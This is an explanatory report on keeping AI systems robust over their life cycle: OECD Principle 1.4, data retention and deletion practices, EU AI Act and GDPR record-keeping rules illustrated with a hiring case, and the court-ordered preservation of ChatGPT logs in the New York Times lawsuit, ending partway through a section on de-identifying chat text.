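# Keeping AI systems robust, secure and safe over their life cycle: data retention, scrubbing and system upgrades

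## What the OECD principle asks, and what data an AI system keeps

An AI system needs maintenance for as long as people use it. Developers collect data, train a model on it, release the model and keep changing it. Someone has to decide how long to keep each kind of data (retention), what to remove from a dataset while keeping the rest (scrubbing), and how to replace a running version with a newer one (upgrading). A poor decision can leave a private conversation on a server for years, or leave engineers without the records they need to find out why a system failed.

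The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which now has 38 member countries, adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, with five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations for national policy. By the time of a 2024 update, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, is the most relevant to maintenance.

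### The content of Principle 1.4

Under part (a), AI systems should be robust, secure and safe "throughout their entire lifecycle". They should work appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risk in normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse" and other adverse conditions. On this wording, a customer's misuse does not excuse a failure that the developer could have foreseen.

Under part (b), people should have the means to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. A third part, on the integrity of information, has little to do with maintenance.

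The OECD lists seven phases in the life cycle of an AI system: planning and design; collecting and processing data; building a model or adapting an existing one; testing and validation; deployment; operation and monitoring; and retirement. The phases often repeat and need not occur in that order. An operator may decide to retire a system at any point while it is running.

*AI Maintenance*, by the IBM researchers Chen and Das (2023), describes a similar cycle as a loop with an inspection between stages. Before training, engineers check the data and delete or correct bad examples. Before deployment, they look for gaps between how the model performed in training and how it will perform in use. After deployment, they monitor the model, and if its performance drops markedly, it goes back to the start for new data or an update. Chen and Das compare this to servicing a car, though their framework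 is a proposal and the analogy is loose in places. A model that engineers have fixed can break again, so records of the tests from one repair are useful at the next.

The wording of part (b) dates from May 2024, when ministers revised the Recommendation. They added the language on overriding, repairing and decommissioning systems so that people could step in when a system misbehaves. They also moved risk management and traceability from Principle 1.4 to Principle 1.5, on accountability. Under Principle 1.5, companies should now manage risk continually in every phase of the life cycle. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records which data, processes and decisions led to a system's output. Principle 1.5 calls for it so that people can analyse those outputs and respond to inquiries.

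Principle 1.4 itself therefore contains nothing about records. The OECD's explanatory page, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, does not reflect the move and still presents traceability and risk management as the two ways to keep a system robust, secure and safe. The page is also more specific about data than the Recommendation. It describes traceability as keeping records of the characteristics of data, such as their sources and how they were cleaned, "but not necessarily the data themselves". On that reading, a developer could delete a dataset and keep a good description of it. Later investigators could learn from the description where a million images came from and which filter the developer ran over them, but they could not look at any of the images to see whether the filter had worked.

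OECD recommendations are "not legally binding". They express a political commitment, and the OECD expects governments that adhere to them to do their best to follow them. The Recommendation sets no retention period, no duty to delete data and no procedure for updating a running system. This vagueness is at least partly deliberate, since the OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and phrases such as "as appropriate" leave the details to whoever applies it. The OECD has since published more practical guidance for companies, on 19 February 2026 according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Binding retention periods have to come from legislation, such as the European Union's AI Act.

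### Robustness, security and safety

The three terms in the title of Principle 1.4 overlap, and the OECD distinguishes them only loosely. It describes robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, "including digital security risks", which makes security part of robustness. Chen and Das also count deliberate tampering with training data as a robustness problem.

Narrower definitions appear in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is revising it. They are easier to work with:

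- **Robustness** means that a system goes on performing as well as before when conditions change, including in ways its designers did not anticipate.
- **Security** means that protective mechanisms preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system against unauthorised access and use. In plainer terms, outsiders cannot read what they should not read, alter what they should not alter, or knock the system out of service.
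- **Safety** means that the system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment.

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI system to read chest X-rays and decide which ones a doctor should look at first. The hospital buys a new scanner whose images have a slightly different contrast, and the model, which learned from the old scanner's images, begins to miss collapsed lungs. This is a failure of robustness because performance fell when conditions changed, without any attack.

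Now suppose the old scanner is still in place and an intruder copies ten thousand patients' X-rays from the server. The system was not secure, even though the model still sorts patients as well as before and nobody's treatment suffers.

A system can be unsafe even when it is robust and secure. Suppose that nobody has broken in and the model misses two collapsed lungs in every hundred, as it did in testing. But the hospital lets scans marked "routine" wait two weeks before a doctor opens them, and a patient whose collapsed lung the model missed dies waiting. The danger came from how the hospital used the model, which performed as specified.

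Real failures often mix the three. The OECD's example is connected cars and home appliances, where weak digital security can become a physical danger. The distinction is still useful for maintenance, because an investigator needs different records in each case. To explain the missed lungs, the hospital has to compare images from the two scanners and rerun the original tests. To find out what the intruder took, it needs a log of who opened which files. To explain the death, it needs to know when the scan entered the queue, what priority the model gave it and when a doctor finally looked at it.

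### The data that a system stores

Those records are only some of what accumulates around a working system. The main kinds, and the parties that typically hold them, are these:

| Kind of data | Contents | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text, images or other examples from which the model learned | The developer; for a public dataset, also its publisher and anyone who downloaded a copy |
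| Weights and checkpoints | The numbers that the model learned, which determine its behaviour, and copies of them from different moments in training | The developer; for a model with downloadable weights, everyone who has a copy of the released version |
| Conversation logs | What users sent to the model and what it answered | The company that runs the service, and often a business that has built its own product on the model |
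| Audit logs | Who used or changed the system, when, and which version was running | The organisation that operates the system, and its cloud provider |
| Test records | Test cases, results and the version that engineers tested | The developer, and sometimes an outside evaluator or a regulator |

No single party in the table has all the data. If the hospital bought its X-ray system from a supplier, the supplier probably has the training data, the old weights and the test results, while the hospital has the patients' images and the record of what its staff did. Reconstructing one bad decision may require data from both, in which case either can prevent it by deleting its share.

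A company can keep the same kind of data for several different periods. On its consumer products, the AI developer Anthropic normally deletes a conversation from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also lists longer periods for some cases. If a user has allowed the company to train on their chats, Anthropic may keep the data for up to five years in de-identified form, with the details that could identify the person removed. If an automated system flags a chat as a breach of the usage rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the system's scores for up to seven. It keeps user feedback, such as a thumbs-up, and the associated data for five years.

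### What happens when somebody deletes data

Deleting a record can take months, and at first the record is only hidden from the user and still exists. When a ChatGPT user deletes a saved chat, it disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives a limit of 30 days for permanent deletion from the company's systems. The limit has exceptions for security and legal obligations, and for chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account. Archiving a chat does not change its retention period, and a file that the user saved separately remains after the chat is deleted.

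Google Cloud, which rents storage and computing power to other companies, describes the later stages of deletion in a document dated May 2024. Google aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours of a request. It may then hold the data for up to 30 days in case the customer made a mistake. After that it removes the data from its active systems, the machines that serve live requests. In most products this means marking the space as free and letting new data overwrite it. Rewriting a very large table to remove a few entries takes a lot of computing, so Google does this at intervals, and removal from active systems generally takes about two months from the request.

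Data in backups take the longest to delete. Google makes daily, weekly and monthly snapshots of its systems so that it can restore them after a disaster, and a customer's data are stored in those snapshots together with everyone else's. Google overwrites each snapshot when its fixed term ends, and commits to completing the whole deletion sequence within about 180 days.

If a provider encrypted the data before storing them, it can quickly make them unreadable by destroying the key. Google uses this method, called cryptographic erasure, in its Cloud Storage product. It also works on backups long before they expire, as long as the data in them depend on the same key.

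The main US reference on data sanitization is NIST's Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. Its second revision became final on 26 September 2025, replacing a version from 2014. It defines sanitization as a process that makes access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Whether data counts as deleted in this sense depends on who is trying to recover it, since a laboratory may be able to recover data that a curious employee cannot.

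Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in the July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, sorted the methods by the kind of data recovery they prevent. "Clearing" a disk overwrites the areas a user can reach, which stops simple recovery through the ordinary interface. "Purging" it makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, while leaving the disk potentially reusable. "Destroying" it makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the disk unusable, for instance by melting it. Overwriting can miss old data on modern drives, which often contain more storage than the user can reach. In the draft's example, a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical space offers the user 900, and old data may sit anywhere in the full 1,024.

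A cloud customer cannot physically destroy the provider's disks or find out which ones hold its files. Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote that destroying the encryption key may be the only workable way to purge data from cloud storage. This typically takes a fraction of a second, but it fails if sensitive data was stored on the device before encryption was turned on, or if another copy of the key survives in a backup or with a third party. A company can therefore rely on this method only if it knows where every copy of the key went. NIST's final revision refers readers to outside standards for most other techniques, but keeps and expands its own guidance on destroying keys.

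All these methods act on stored files, but they do not affect what a model has already learned from those files. Anthropic tells users that a chat they delete will not go into future training but will remain in training runs already under way and in models that have finished training.

### The conflict between keeping and deleting

If a patient's family complains to a hospital six months after a missed diagnosis, engineers can reproduce the error if the hospital still has the image, the model's output and the model's version number, and the supplier still has that version's weights. Without the image, they can confirm what the model answered but cannot reproduce the error. They also cannot test whether a newer version has fixed the error if the old weights are gone. The supplier can return to an earlier version after a bad update only if it has kept one. The override and repair that Principle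 1.4 calls for depend on such records, as does the traceability in Principle 1.5.

Each of those records could also be stolen. The image identifies a patient, and the intruder in the earlier example could steal it only because the hospital had stored it. NIST lists the theft of models and training data among the common security concerns for AI systems. Old weights are also a risk because a model can memorise examples from its training data, so a checkpoint may still contain data that its developer has deleted everywhere else.

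The Recommendation contains both sides of this conflict. Principle 1.2 includes privacy and data protection among the values that companies should respect throughout the life cycle, and Principle 1.5 asks them to keep datasets and decisions traceable. The OECD calls its principles complementary, asks readers to consider them as a whole, and does not rank them. NIST acknowledges more openly in its framework that trade-offs between such aims are usual, and it leaves the choice to the people who know the context.

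The partial solutions all have drawbacks. A company can keep a description of its data instead of the data itself, but then it can't re-examine the data. Removing names lowers the risk to the people in the data, but may also remove detail that would have explained a fault. Short retention periods limit what a thief can take, but they don't help with a fault discovered a year later. Google's deletion schedule involves a similar compromise. The 30-day recovery period and six months of backups protect customers against accidents and disasters, but data that customers wanted deleted may still exist throughout that time.

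The decision does not always rest with the company, either. Chandramouli and Hibbard strongly advised system owners to consult records and privacy officers before wiping anything, because US law forbids federal agencies to destroy official records outside set procedures. Courts can also demand whatever a company has stored and order it to stop deleting data, which is why OpenAI's 30-day promise has an exception for legal requirements.

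## How long European law requires records to be kept

Two European Union laws contain most of the binding rules on how long an AI system's records are kept. The AI Act, published in July 2024, sets minimum periods for keeping records about systems that could do serious harm. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, so the log of a system that ranks job applicants usually comes under both laws.

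### Record-keeping under the AI Act

The record-keeping duties cover systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among those uses. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that is already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The hospital's X-ray system would probably fall under Annex I. The act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

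Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help people notice when the system becomes risky or has changed substantially, monitor it after its sale, and check how it operates. The act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result.

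The provider of a hiring system has to work out for itself which events to log. Technical standards may eventually help, but they are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

Articles 19 and 26(6) set the retention period for logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* page and the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu give nearly identical wording for deployers and providers. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. For a hiring system, the duty probably falls mainly on the supplier if the supplier hosts it, and mainly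 on the employer if the employer runs it on its own servers. Neither article specifies when the six months begin. The natural reading is that the period runs separately for each log entry, from the moment the system records it.

The provider must keep documents about the system available to national authorities for much longer, ten years. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, these include the technical documentation, the quality management records and the provider's formal declaration that the system complies with EU law. The ten years start when the system goes on the market, so they can end while customers are still using it. Each member state has to decide how the documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt.

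According to *Recital 71* of the act, on Mishcon de Reya's website, the documentation should cover the system's capabilities and limitations, its algorithms and data, and the training and testing processes. This calls for a description of the training data, but the act sets no period for keeping the data themselves. That is consistent with the OECD's view that traceability does not necessarily require the data themselves.

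The AI Act sometimes requires developers to delete data. To find out whether a hiring system treats an ethnic minority worse, a developer may need to know applicants' ethnic origin. The GDPR treats ethnic origin as a special category of data, like health and religion, and normally prohibits its use. Article 4a allows developers to use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The developer may not share the data with other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or when their retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also keep a record of why it needed them. If the bias returns in a later version of the system, the developer may have to collect the data again.

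Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them shortly beforehand. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The Omnibus did not change the wording of those four articles, but it moved the rule on bias data from Article 10(5) to the new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. Article 4a already applies, so that developers can look for bias before their other duties begin.

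A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For Annex I systems, the Commission may also limit some duties, including logging and documentation, where product-safety law gives at least equal protection. It must specify those cases by August 2027.

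The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, override a company's normal deletion schedule. The Office may order a company it supervises to keep all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Office mainly supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms. The provision sets no maximum period for such an order.

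### Storage limitation and erasure under the GDPR

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(e), an organisation may keep data in a form that "permits identification of data subjects" only for as long as its purposes require. It may keep the data longer only for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, with safeguards. The article sets no fixed period, so in practice a company has to name a purpose for each kind of data, decide how long that purpose lasts, and be ready to defend its answer to a regulator.

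Article 17 gives people a right to erasure only on certain grounds, mainly that the organisation no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn the consent it relied on or successfully objected to the processing, or that the processing was unlawful. Even then, the organisation may refuse to the extent that it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Other exceptions cover freedom of expression, public health, archiving and research. The organisation normally has a month to respond and must give reasons if it refuses.

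Under Article 2(7), as amended, the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, except through its rule on bias data and its rule on reusing personal data in test environments that regulators supervise.

### A retention schedule for a hiring system

Suppose a logistics company in Hamburg buys a system that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. The supplier put this version on the market on 10 December 2027, just after the rules for Annex III systems began to apply. A woman called Leyla applies on 3 January 2028. The system gives her 61 points out of 100 and ranks her 48th of 210 applicants. A recruiter confirms the ranking, and she receives a rejection on 3 March. On 3 April, she asks both companies to erase everything they hold about her.

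Under German law, she has two months from the rejection to claim compensation for discrimination, and then three months from making the claim to go to court. The employer therefore plans to keep rejected applications for six months after the rejection, which leaves a month to spare. The two companies' schedule might look like this:

| Record and holder | Legal basis | Planned period | Response to the request of 3 April |
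|---|---|---|---|
| Application (employer) | GDPR Article 6(1)(b), steps before a possible contract; after the rejection, Article 6(1)(f), a legitimate interest in defending claims | Until 3 September 2028 | Lock the file; delete it soon after 3 May if she makes no claim |
| Score and rank (employer) | Same as the application | Until 3 September 2028 | Same as the application |
| Event log (employer, and the supplier if it holds a copy) | GDPR Article 6(1)(c), a legal obligation, with AI Act Articles 26(6) and 19 | Until 3 July 2028, six months after the entry | Keep the entry until 3 July, then delete it |
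| Sensitive data for bias tests (supplier) | AI Act Article 4a, with GDPR Articles 6(1)(f) and 9(2)(g) | Until the supplier has corrected the bias, and no later than 30 June 2028 | Delete her data if she is in the test group |
| Training set (supplier) | GDPR Article 6(1)(f), a legitimate interest in improving the product | Until the supplier has tested the next version, and no longer than two years | Remove her application, or leave it out of the next set |
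| Technical documentation (supplier) | AI Act Article 18 | Until 10 December 2037 | Nothing to erase if the documents contain no applicants' data |

The employer can refuse to delete the application in April because Leyla could still bring a claim, and it would need the file to defend itself. That reason becomes much weaker after 3 May. Keeping every file until September is defensible as a general rule, but once somebody asks for erasure, the employer must consider the individual case. If Leyla makes a claim, the employer may keep the file until the dispute is over.

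The score is also personal data, because it is an assessment of her. If she suspects discrimination, it may be her best evidence, and she would do better to ask the employer to restrict the data under Article 18 of the GDPR. That would require the employer to store the data without using them for anything else.

The employer has a stronger reason to refuse to delete Leyla's entry in the event log. The entry contains an application number, the version of the system, the time, her score and rank, and a code for the recruiter who confirmed the result. The AI Act requires the employer to keep it for at least six months, and the GDPR's exception for legal obligations applies for those six months. To keep the log until September as well, the employer would have to argue that eight months was the "appropriate" period for a hiring system, because the minimum would no longer be enough to justify it.

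The answer would be different in December 2026. The duty to keep logs does not apply yet, so an employer that received the same request now could not refuse on that ground. To refuse, it would have to show that it needed the log for a possible claim or still needed the data for the purpose it collected them for.

The supplier has weaker grounds for keeping the training set. The AI Act does not require anyone to keep one, so the supplier cannot rely on the exception for legal obligations. Leyla sent her application to get a job, so the supplier would first have to show that it may use it for training at all. If she objects, the supplier has to demonstrate compelling reasons that outweigh her interests, which is hard when it has 400,000 other applications. If it had already trained on her application, deleting the file would not settle whether the model itself contains her personal data.

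She is unlikely to be in the bias test. On its face, the ban on sharing sensitive data prevents the employer from sending the supplier a list of applicants' ethnic origins for the test. The supplier would have to collect the data itself, perhaps from volunteers, or the employer could run its own test under Article 4a. Either may keep the overall result, for example that applicants from one group scored four points lower on average, after deleting the individual answers.

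If the supplier wrote the documentation carefully, it should cause no difficulty. But test reports often include examples, and an engineer may have used a real CV as one. The ten-year duty covers the report, but it would be hard to argue that the duty also requires keeping a named applicant's CV when an invented one would illustrate the same point.

### Whether the two laws conflict

The schedule covers every record, but a critic could still argue that the laws contradict each other. The employer stores a log about 210 people for six months although it has no reason to think anything went wrong. The GDPR requires it to have a definite purpose for keeping personal data, but the log is partly meant to reveal problems that nobody has thought of yet.

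The exceptions also refer to each other. The right to erasure does not apply where the law requires the data to be kept, and the duty to keep logs does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. If any erasure request could override the six-month minimum, the minimum would mean little for logs that contain personal data, but if none could, the exception for data protection law would have no effect. The most plausible reading is that the minimum applies in ordinary cases, because the GDPR has no general time limit that could replace it, but not where data protection law specifically requires earlier deletion, for instance because the employer collected the data unlawfully. No court has had to decide the question, since the duty to keep logs does not yet apply.

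*AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, describes the minimum retention period as mostly helpful to companies, because they find it hard to prove how long they need a log and a statutory period gives them a justification to put in their retention schedules. The post adds that companies still have to consider the particular data in each log.

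On this view, a company can satisfy both laws by how it stores the data. It can limit what staff may use the log for, so that a recruiter cannot look up Leyla's old score when she applies again next year. It can also replace her name with a pseudonym, here the application number, and keep the table that links numbers to names in a separate system with different authorised users. When the employer deletes her application in May, it also deletes her line in the table. The log entry remains until July and still counts towards statistics on how the system behaves, but a thief who copied the log would find no names in it.

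This works well for routine monitoring, but the GDPR still covers the log, because pseudonymised data remain personal data for anyone who can reasonably trace them back to a person. The Commission has proposed changing the definition of personal data so that it depends on who holds the data. A supplier that had a copy of the log but couldn't identify Leyla could then argue that her request didn't apply to its copy. The EU's two main data protection authorities opposed the change in February 2026, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*.

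The governments of the member states appear to agree with them. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their joint position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that the governments want to keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current definition applies for now.

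### When a log is useless without personal data

Separate storage and pseudonyms do not work when the personal details are the evidence. Datenschutz notizen gives the example of a system that begins to reject applicants from a particular area. An engineer could not discover this from application numbers and scores alone. The log, or something linked to it, would have to contain postcodes. Detecting age discrimination would require a birth year or a graduation date. A postcode, a birth year and the name of a last employer are together enough to identify many people, but without these details the log no longer serves one of the main purposes for which Article 12 requires it.

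Individual errors are even harder to investigate. Suppose the system gave Leyla only 61 points because it misread two years of parental leave as unemployment. Her log entry contains the score but not the reason, and the employer deleted her CV in May at her request. The employer could no longer reproduce the error without the CV, just as the hospital couldn't without the X-ray image.

Replacing names with numbers does little to protect people's identities in face recognition logs. For remote biometric systems, Article 12 requires the log to include the input that led to a match, which will often be a picture of somebody's face. The operator can restrict access and delete the record as soon as the law allows, but it cannot separate the identity from the evidence. The act requires immediate deletion in one situation, when the police use such a system to look for a suspect in recorded material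 and the judge or authority in charge then refuses permission. The police must then stop and delete the personal data linked to that use.

An employer can save some of the evidence by calculating statistics before it deletes the log, such as average scores by district and age group, and merging small groups so that nobody is recognisable. It may keep these statistics indefinitely because they are no longer personal data. However, it must choose the categories in advance, and an employer looking for differences by district and age would not have counted parental leave. The employer could also ask some applicants for permission to keep their CVs as test cases, but consent is a weak basis in hiring because applicants may feel unable to refuse and can withdraw it at any time.

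## The court order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

On 13 May 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The order came in a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. Other publishers have since joined, including the Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and Ziff Davis, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The publishers accuse OpenAI of copying millions of articles to train its models. OpenAI relies on fair use, a US legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent.

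The publishers also claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers, which they call regurgitation. To prove this and show how often it happens, they wanted to read the answers that real users had received. They were also looking for answers in which ChatGPT had fetched an article from the web and drawn on it, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The best evidence of both was in OpenAI's conversation logs, some of which OpenAI was routinely deleting.

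### Ordinary deletion and the duty to keep evidence

OpenAI routinely erases deleted chats within 30 days. According to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company also automatically removes data sent through its API from its logs after 30 days. Other businesses use the API to connect their software to OpenAI's models. On business plans for large organisations, the customer's administrators decide how long to keep conversations.

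OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable tables for 30 days. It then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage, according to the publishers' July 2026 motion asking the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Compression saves space, but engineers have to retrieve and unpack a compressed log before they can search it.

A company facing a lawsuit in the United States has to suspend its routine deletion of relevant material, which lawyers call a legal hold. The duty begins when the company has notice that the evidence matters to a lawsuit, even without a court order. If a party loses electronic evidence it should have kept, and the loss harms the other side, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows the court to do what is necessary to cure the harm. The court may presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent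 of it.

The relevant logs were hard to identify. Most people who use ChatGPT never ask it about a newspaper article. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its output logs, and OpenAI replied that it had no technology for isolating the conversations that referred to the publishers' content. According to OpenAI, then, it could either keep all the logs or continue deleting them.

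### From refusal to order

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused the publishers' request for "wholesale preservation of the output log data". She did so at a conference on 22 January 2025, where she also asked whether OpenAI could separate the chats of users who had requested deletion, or anonymise them. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations" around the world.

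Four months later she changed her position and ordered OpenAI to stop erasing output logs from then on and to store separately any that were due for deletion. This applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. Wang (2025), in *Order*, explained that OpenAI still had not said whether it would separate and keep the deleted data without a court order. The January discussion had also focused on the many billions of conversations that OpenAI retained, but a later letter from the publishers suggested that the number it deleted was significant too.

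Two days later, OpenAI asked her to reconsider, without success. District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the remaining logs would understate the infringement. The inference is speculative, since people also delete chats about their health or their marriage. But a court can order a party to preserve evidence without knowing what is in it, and without the order the chats would have been deleted before anyone could check them.

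### Customers whom the order did not affect

The order covered people with a free, Plus or Pro account, small organisations on the Team plan, and most businesses that used the API. Wang clarified at a conference on 27 May that it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI told customers that its Edu plan for universities was also unaffected.

The order also did not affect businesses with a zero data retention agreement, because OpenAI never logged their prompts or answers and so had nothing to preserve. Wang's order to stop deleting logs did not require OpenAI to start recording conversations that it did not store.

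OpenAI could therefore erase a large company's deleted chats within 30 days, but it had to keep those of a person who had asked about a pregnancy on a free account. It stored the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations.

The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides that the court entered in October. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allows OpenAI to resume its usual deletion of new data but requires it to keep what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The document gives no reason for this exemption, but the most likely one is the right to erasure in those countries, since a US court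 order is not an obligation under European law.

The exemption came late for European users. Wang's order had no exception by location, so OpenAI could have kept a chat that someone in Lyon deleted in May for four months longer than normal. The exemption also doesn't cover accounts associated with 89 web domains that the publishers listed, many of which belong to small news sites. OpenAI agreed to keep preserving the logs of those accounts, wherever they are. The publishers presumably suspect some of these sites of using ChatGPT to rewrite their articles.

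### The sample of 20 million conversations

The parties went on to fight over a different set of chats from those saved under the May order. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would not hand over the saved chats to anyone "at this time". The publishers instead asked for a sample of the logs that OpenAI had retained in the ordinary way between December 2022 and November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise logs. The sample therefore can't be used to test Judge Stein's inference about why people delete chats.

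OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI estimated that it would need about 36 weeks to prepare 120 million conversations and 12 weeks to prepare 20 million. Its engineers would have to retrieve, decompress and process the old logs before removing personal details. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, estimated that removing those details from 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks. Preparing six times as many conversations would have taken only three times as long, which suggests that much of the work did not depend on the number of conversations.

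Sample size matters when people are looking for something rare. If ChatGPT reproduced a long passage from an article in one conversation out of every 100,000 (an invented rate), 20 million conversations would contain about 200 examples and 120 million would contain about 1,200. Two hundred examples would probably be enough to estimate the overall rate, but might not be enough to show which newspapers were affected or whether the copying became rarer after OpenAI changed its filters.

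The publishers accepted a sample of 20 million conversations as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and proposed to search it for conversations that involved the publishers' works. Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over the full sample and refused to reconsider in December. On 5 January 2026, Stein affirmed Wang's orders, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported.

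### Privacy and relevance

OpenAI objected mainly that nearly all of these conversations belonged to people with no connection to the lawsuit. It argued that at least 99.99% of them were irrelevant, which would leave at most 2,000 relevant conversations in the sample. In a December memorandum to Stein, OpenAI (2025) wrote that disclosure on this scale could not be reconciled with the rule that the exchange of evidence should be proportionate to the needs of a case. A search would have given the publishers the relevant conversations, up to 2,000 of them, and kept the rest private.

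The publishers did not trust OpenAI to choose the conversations. In a November 2025 letter, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. The publishers also had a reason to want conversations without any newspaper text, because showing how common copying is requires knowing how many conversations did not involve it. And a search for exact matches would miss an answer that closely paraphrased an article without naming the newspaper.

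Wang accepted that users' privacy mattered but did not think it outweighed the publishers' need for the logs. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Log Jam*, she rejected OpenAI's claim that the publishers had conceded the 99.99% figure. She found the sample of 20 million consumer logs proportionate, noting that OpenAI retained tens of billions, so the sample was at most 0.2% of the total. OpenAI would remove identifying details first, and a confidentiality order would restrict how the publishers could use the logs.

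Stein considered the privacy interest weaker than in an earlier wiretap case that OpenAI had used as a comparison, because users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He added that OpenAI had identified no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome method available.

His reasoning is persuasive for someone who left a chat in their history for two years, but it would be less persuasive for someone who deleted a chat that OpenAI had promised would be gone in 30 days. Stein didn't have to rule on the second situation in January, because the sample contained no deleted chats.

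OpenAI also complained that Wang and the Times had relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit. It argued that one company's decision set no precedent for the privacy of another company's users.

### How to remove identities from free text

Much of the court's reasoning on privacy depended on de-identification. This is fairly simple in a database, where names are in one column and phone numbers in another, but in a conversation they can appear anywhere. A user may paste in a CV, mention a sister by her first name, or sign a letter that ChatGPT has just drafted.

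Software usually begins by matching patterns. An email address has an "@" followed by a domain, and a payment card number has a set length and a final digit that the software can check by arithmetic. Pattern matching is fast and reliable for such details, but it misses phone numbers written out in words and is of little use for names.

Developers find names, places and employers with detectors trained on text in which people have marked the identifying words. The detector uses each word's context to estimate how likely the word is to identify somebody. It can learn that "Florence" is probably a person in "Florence is off sick" and a city in "a weekend in Florence". The operator sets a threshold, and the software removes every word that scores above it.

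The software then has to replace each name it removes. A blank is the simplest choice, but it makes a conversation about three colleagues hard to follow. With a consistent label such as PERSON-2, readers can track who did what. The software can also insert invented names, so that if the detector misses a real name, readers can't easily tell it from the false ones. This protects people well, but it changes the text, which is awkward when the text is needed as evidence.

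A detector can miss a real identifier or remove a harmless word. **Recall** is the share of real identifiers that it finds, and **precision** is the share of its removals that were real identifiers. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 20 million conversations have an average of 1,000 words, and that each contains three one-word identifiers, or 60 million in total. An operator can run the software at a moderate threshold or a strict one:

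| Invented example | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98% | 99.9% |
| Precision | 95% | 1% |
| Identifiers removed | 58.8 million | 59.94 million |
| Identifiers that survive | 1.2 million | 60,000 |
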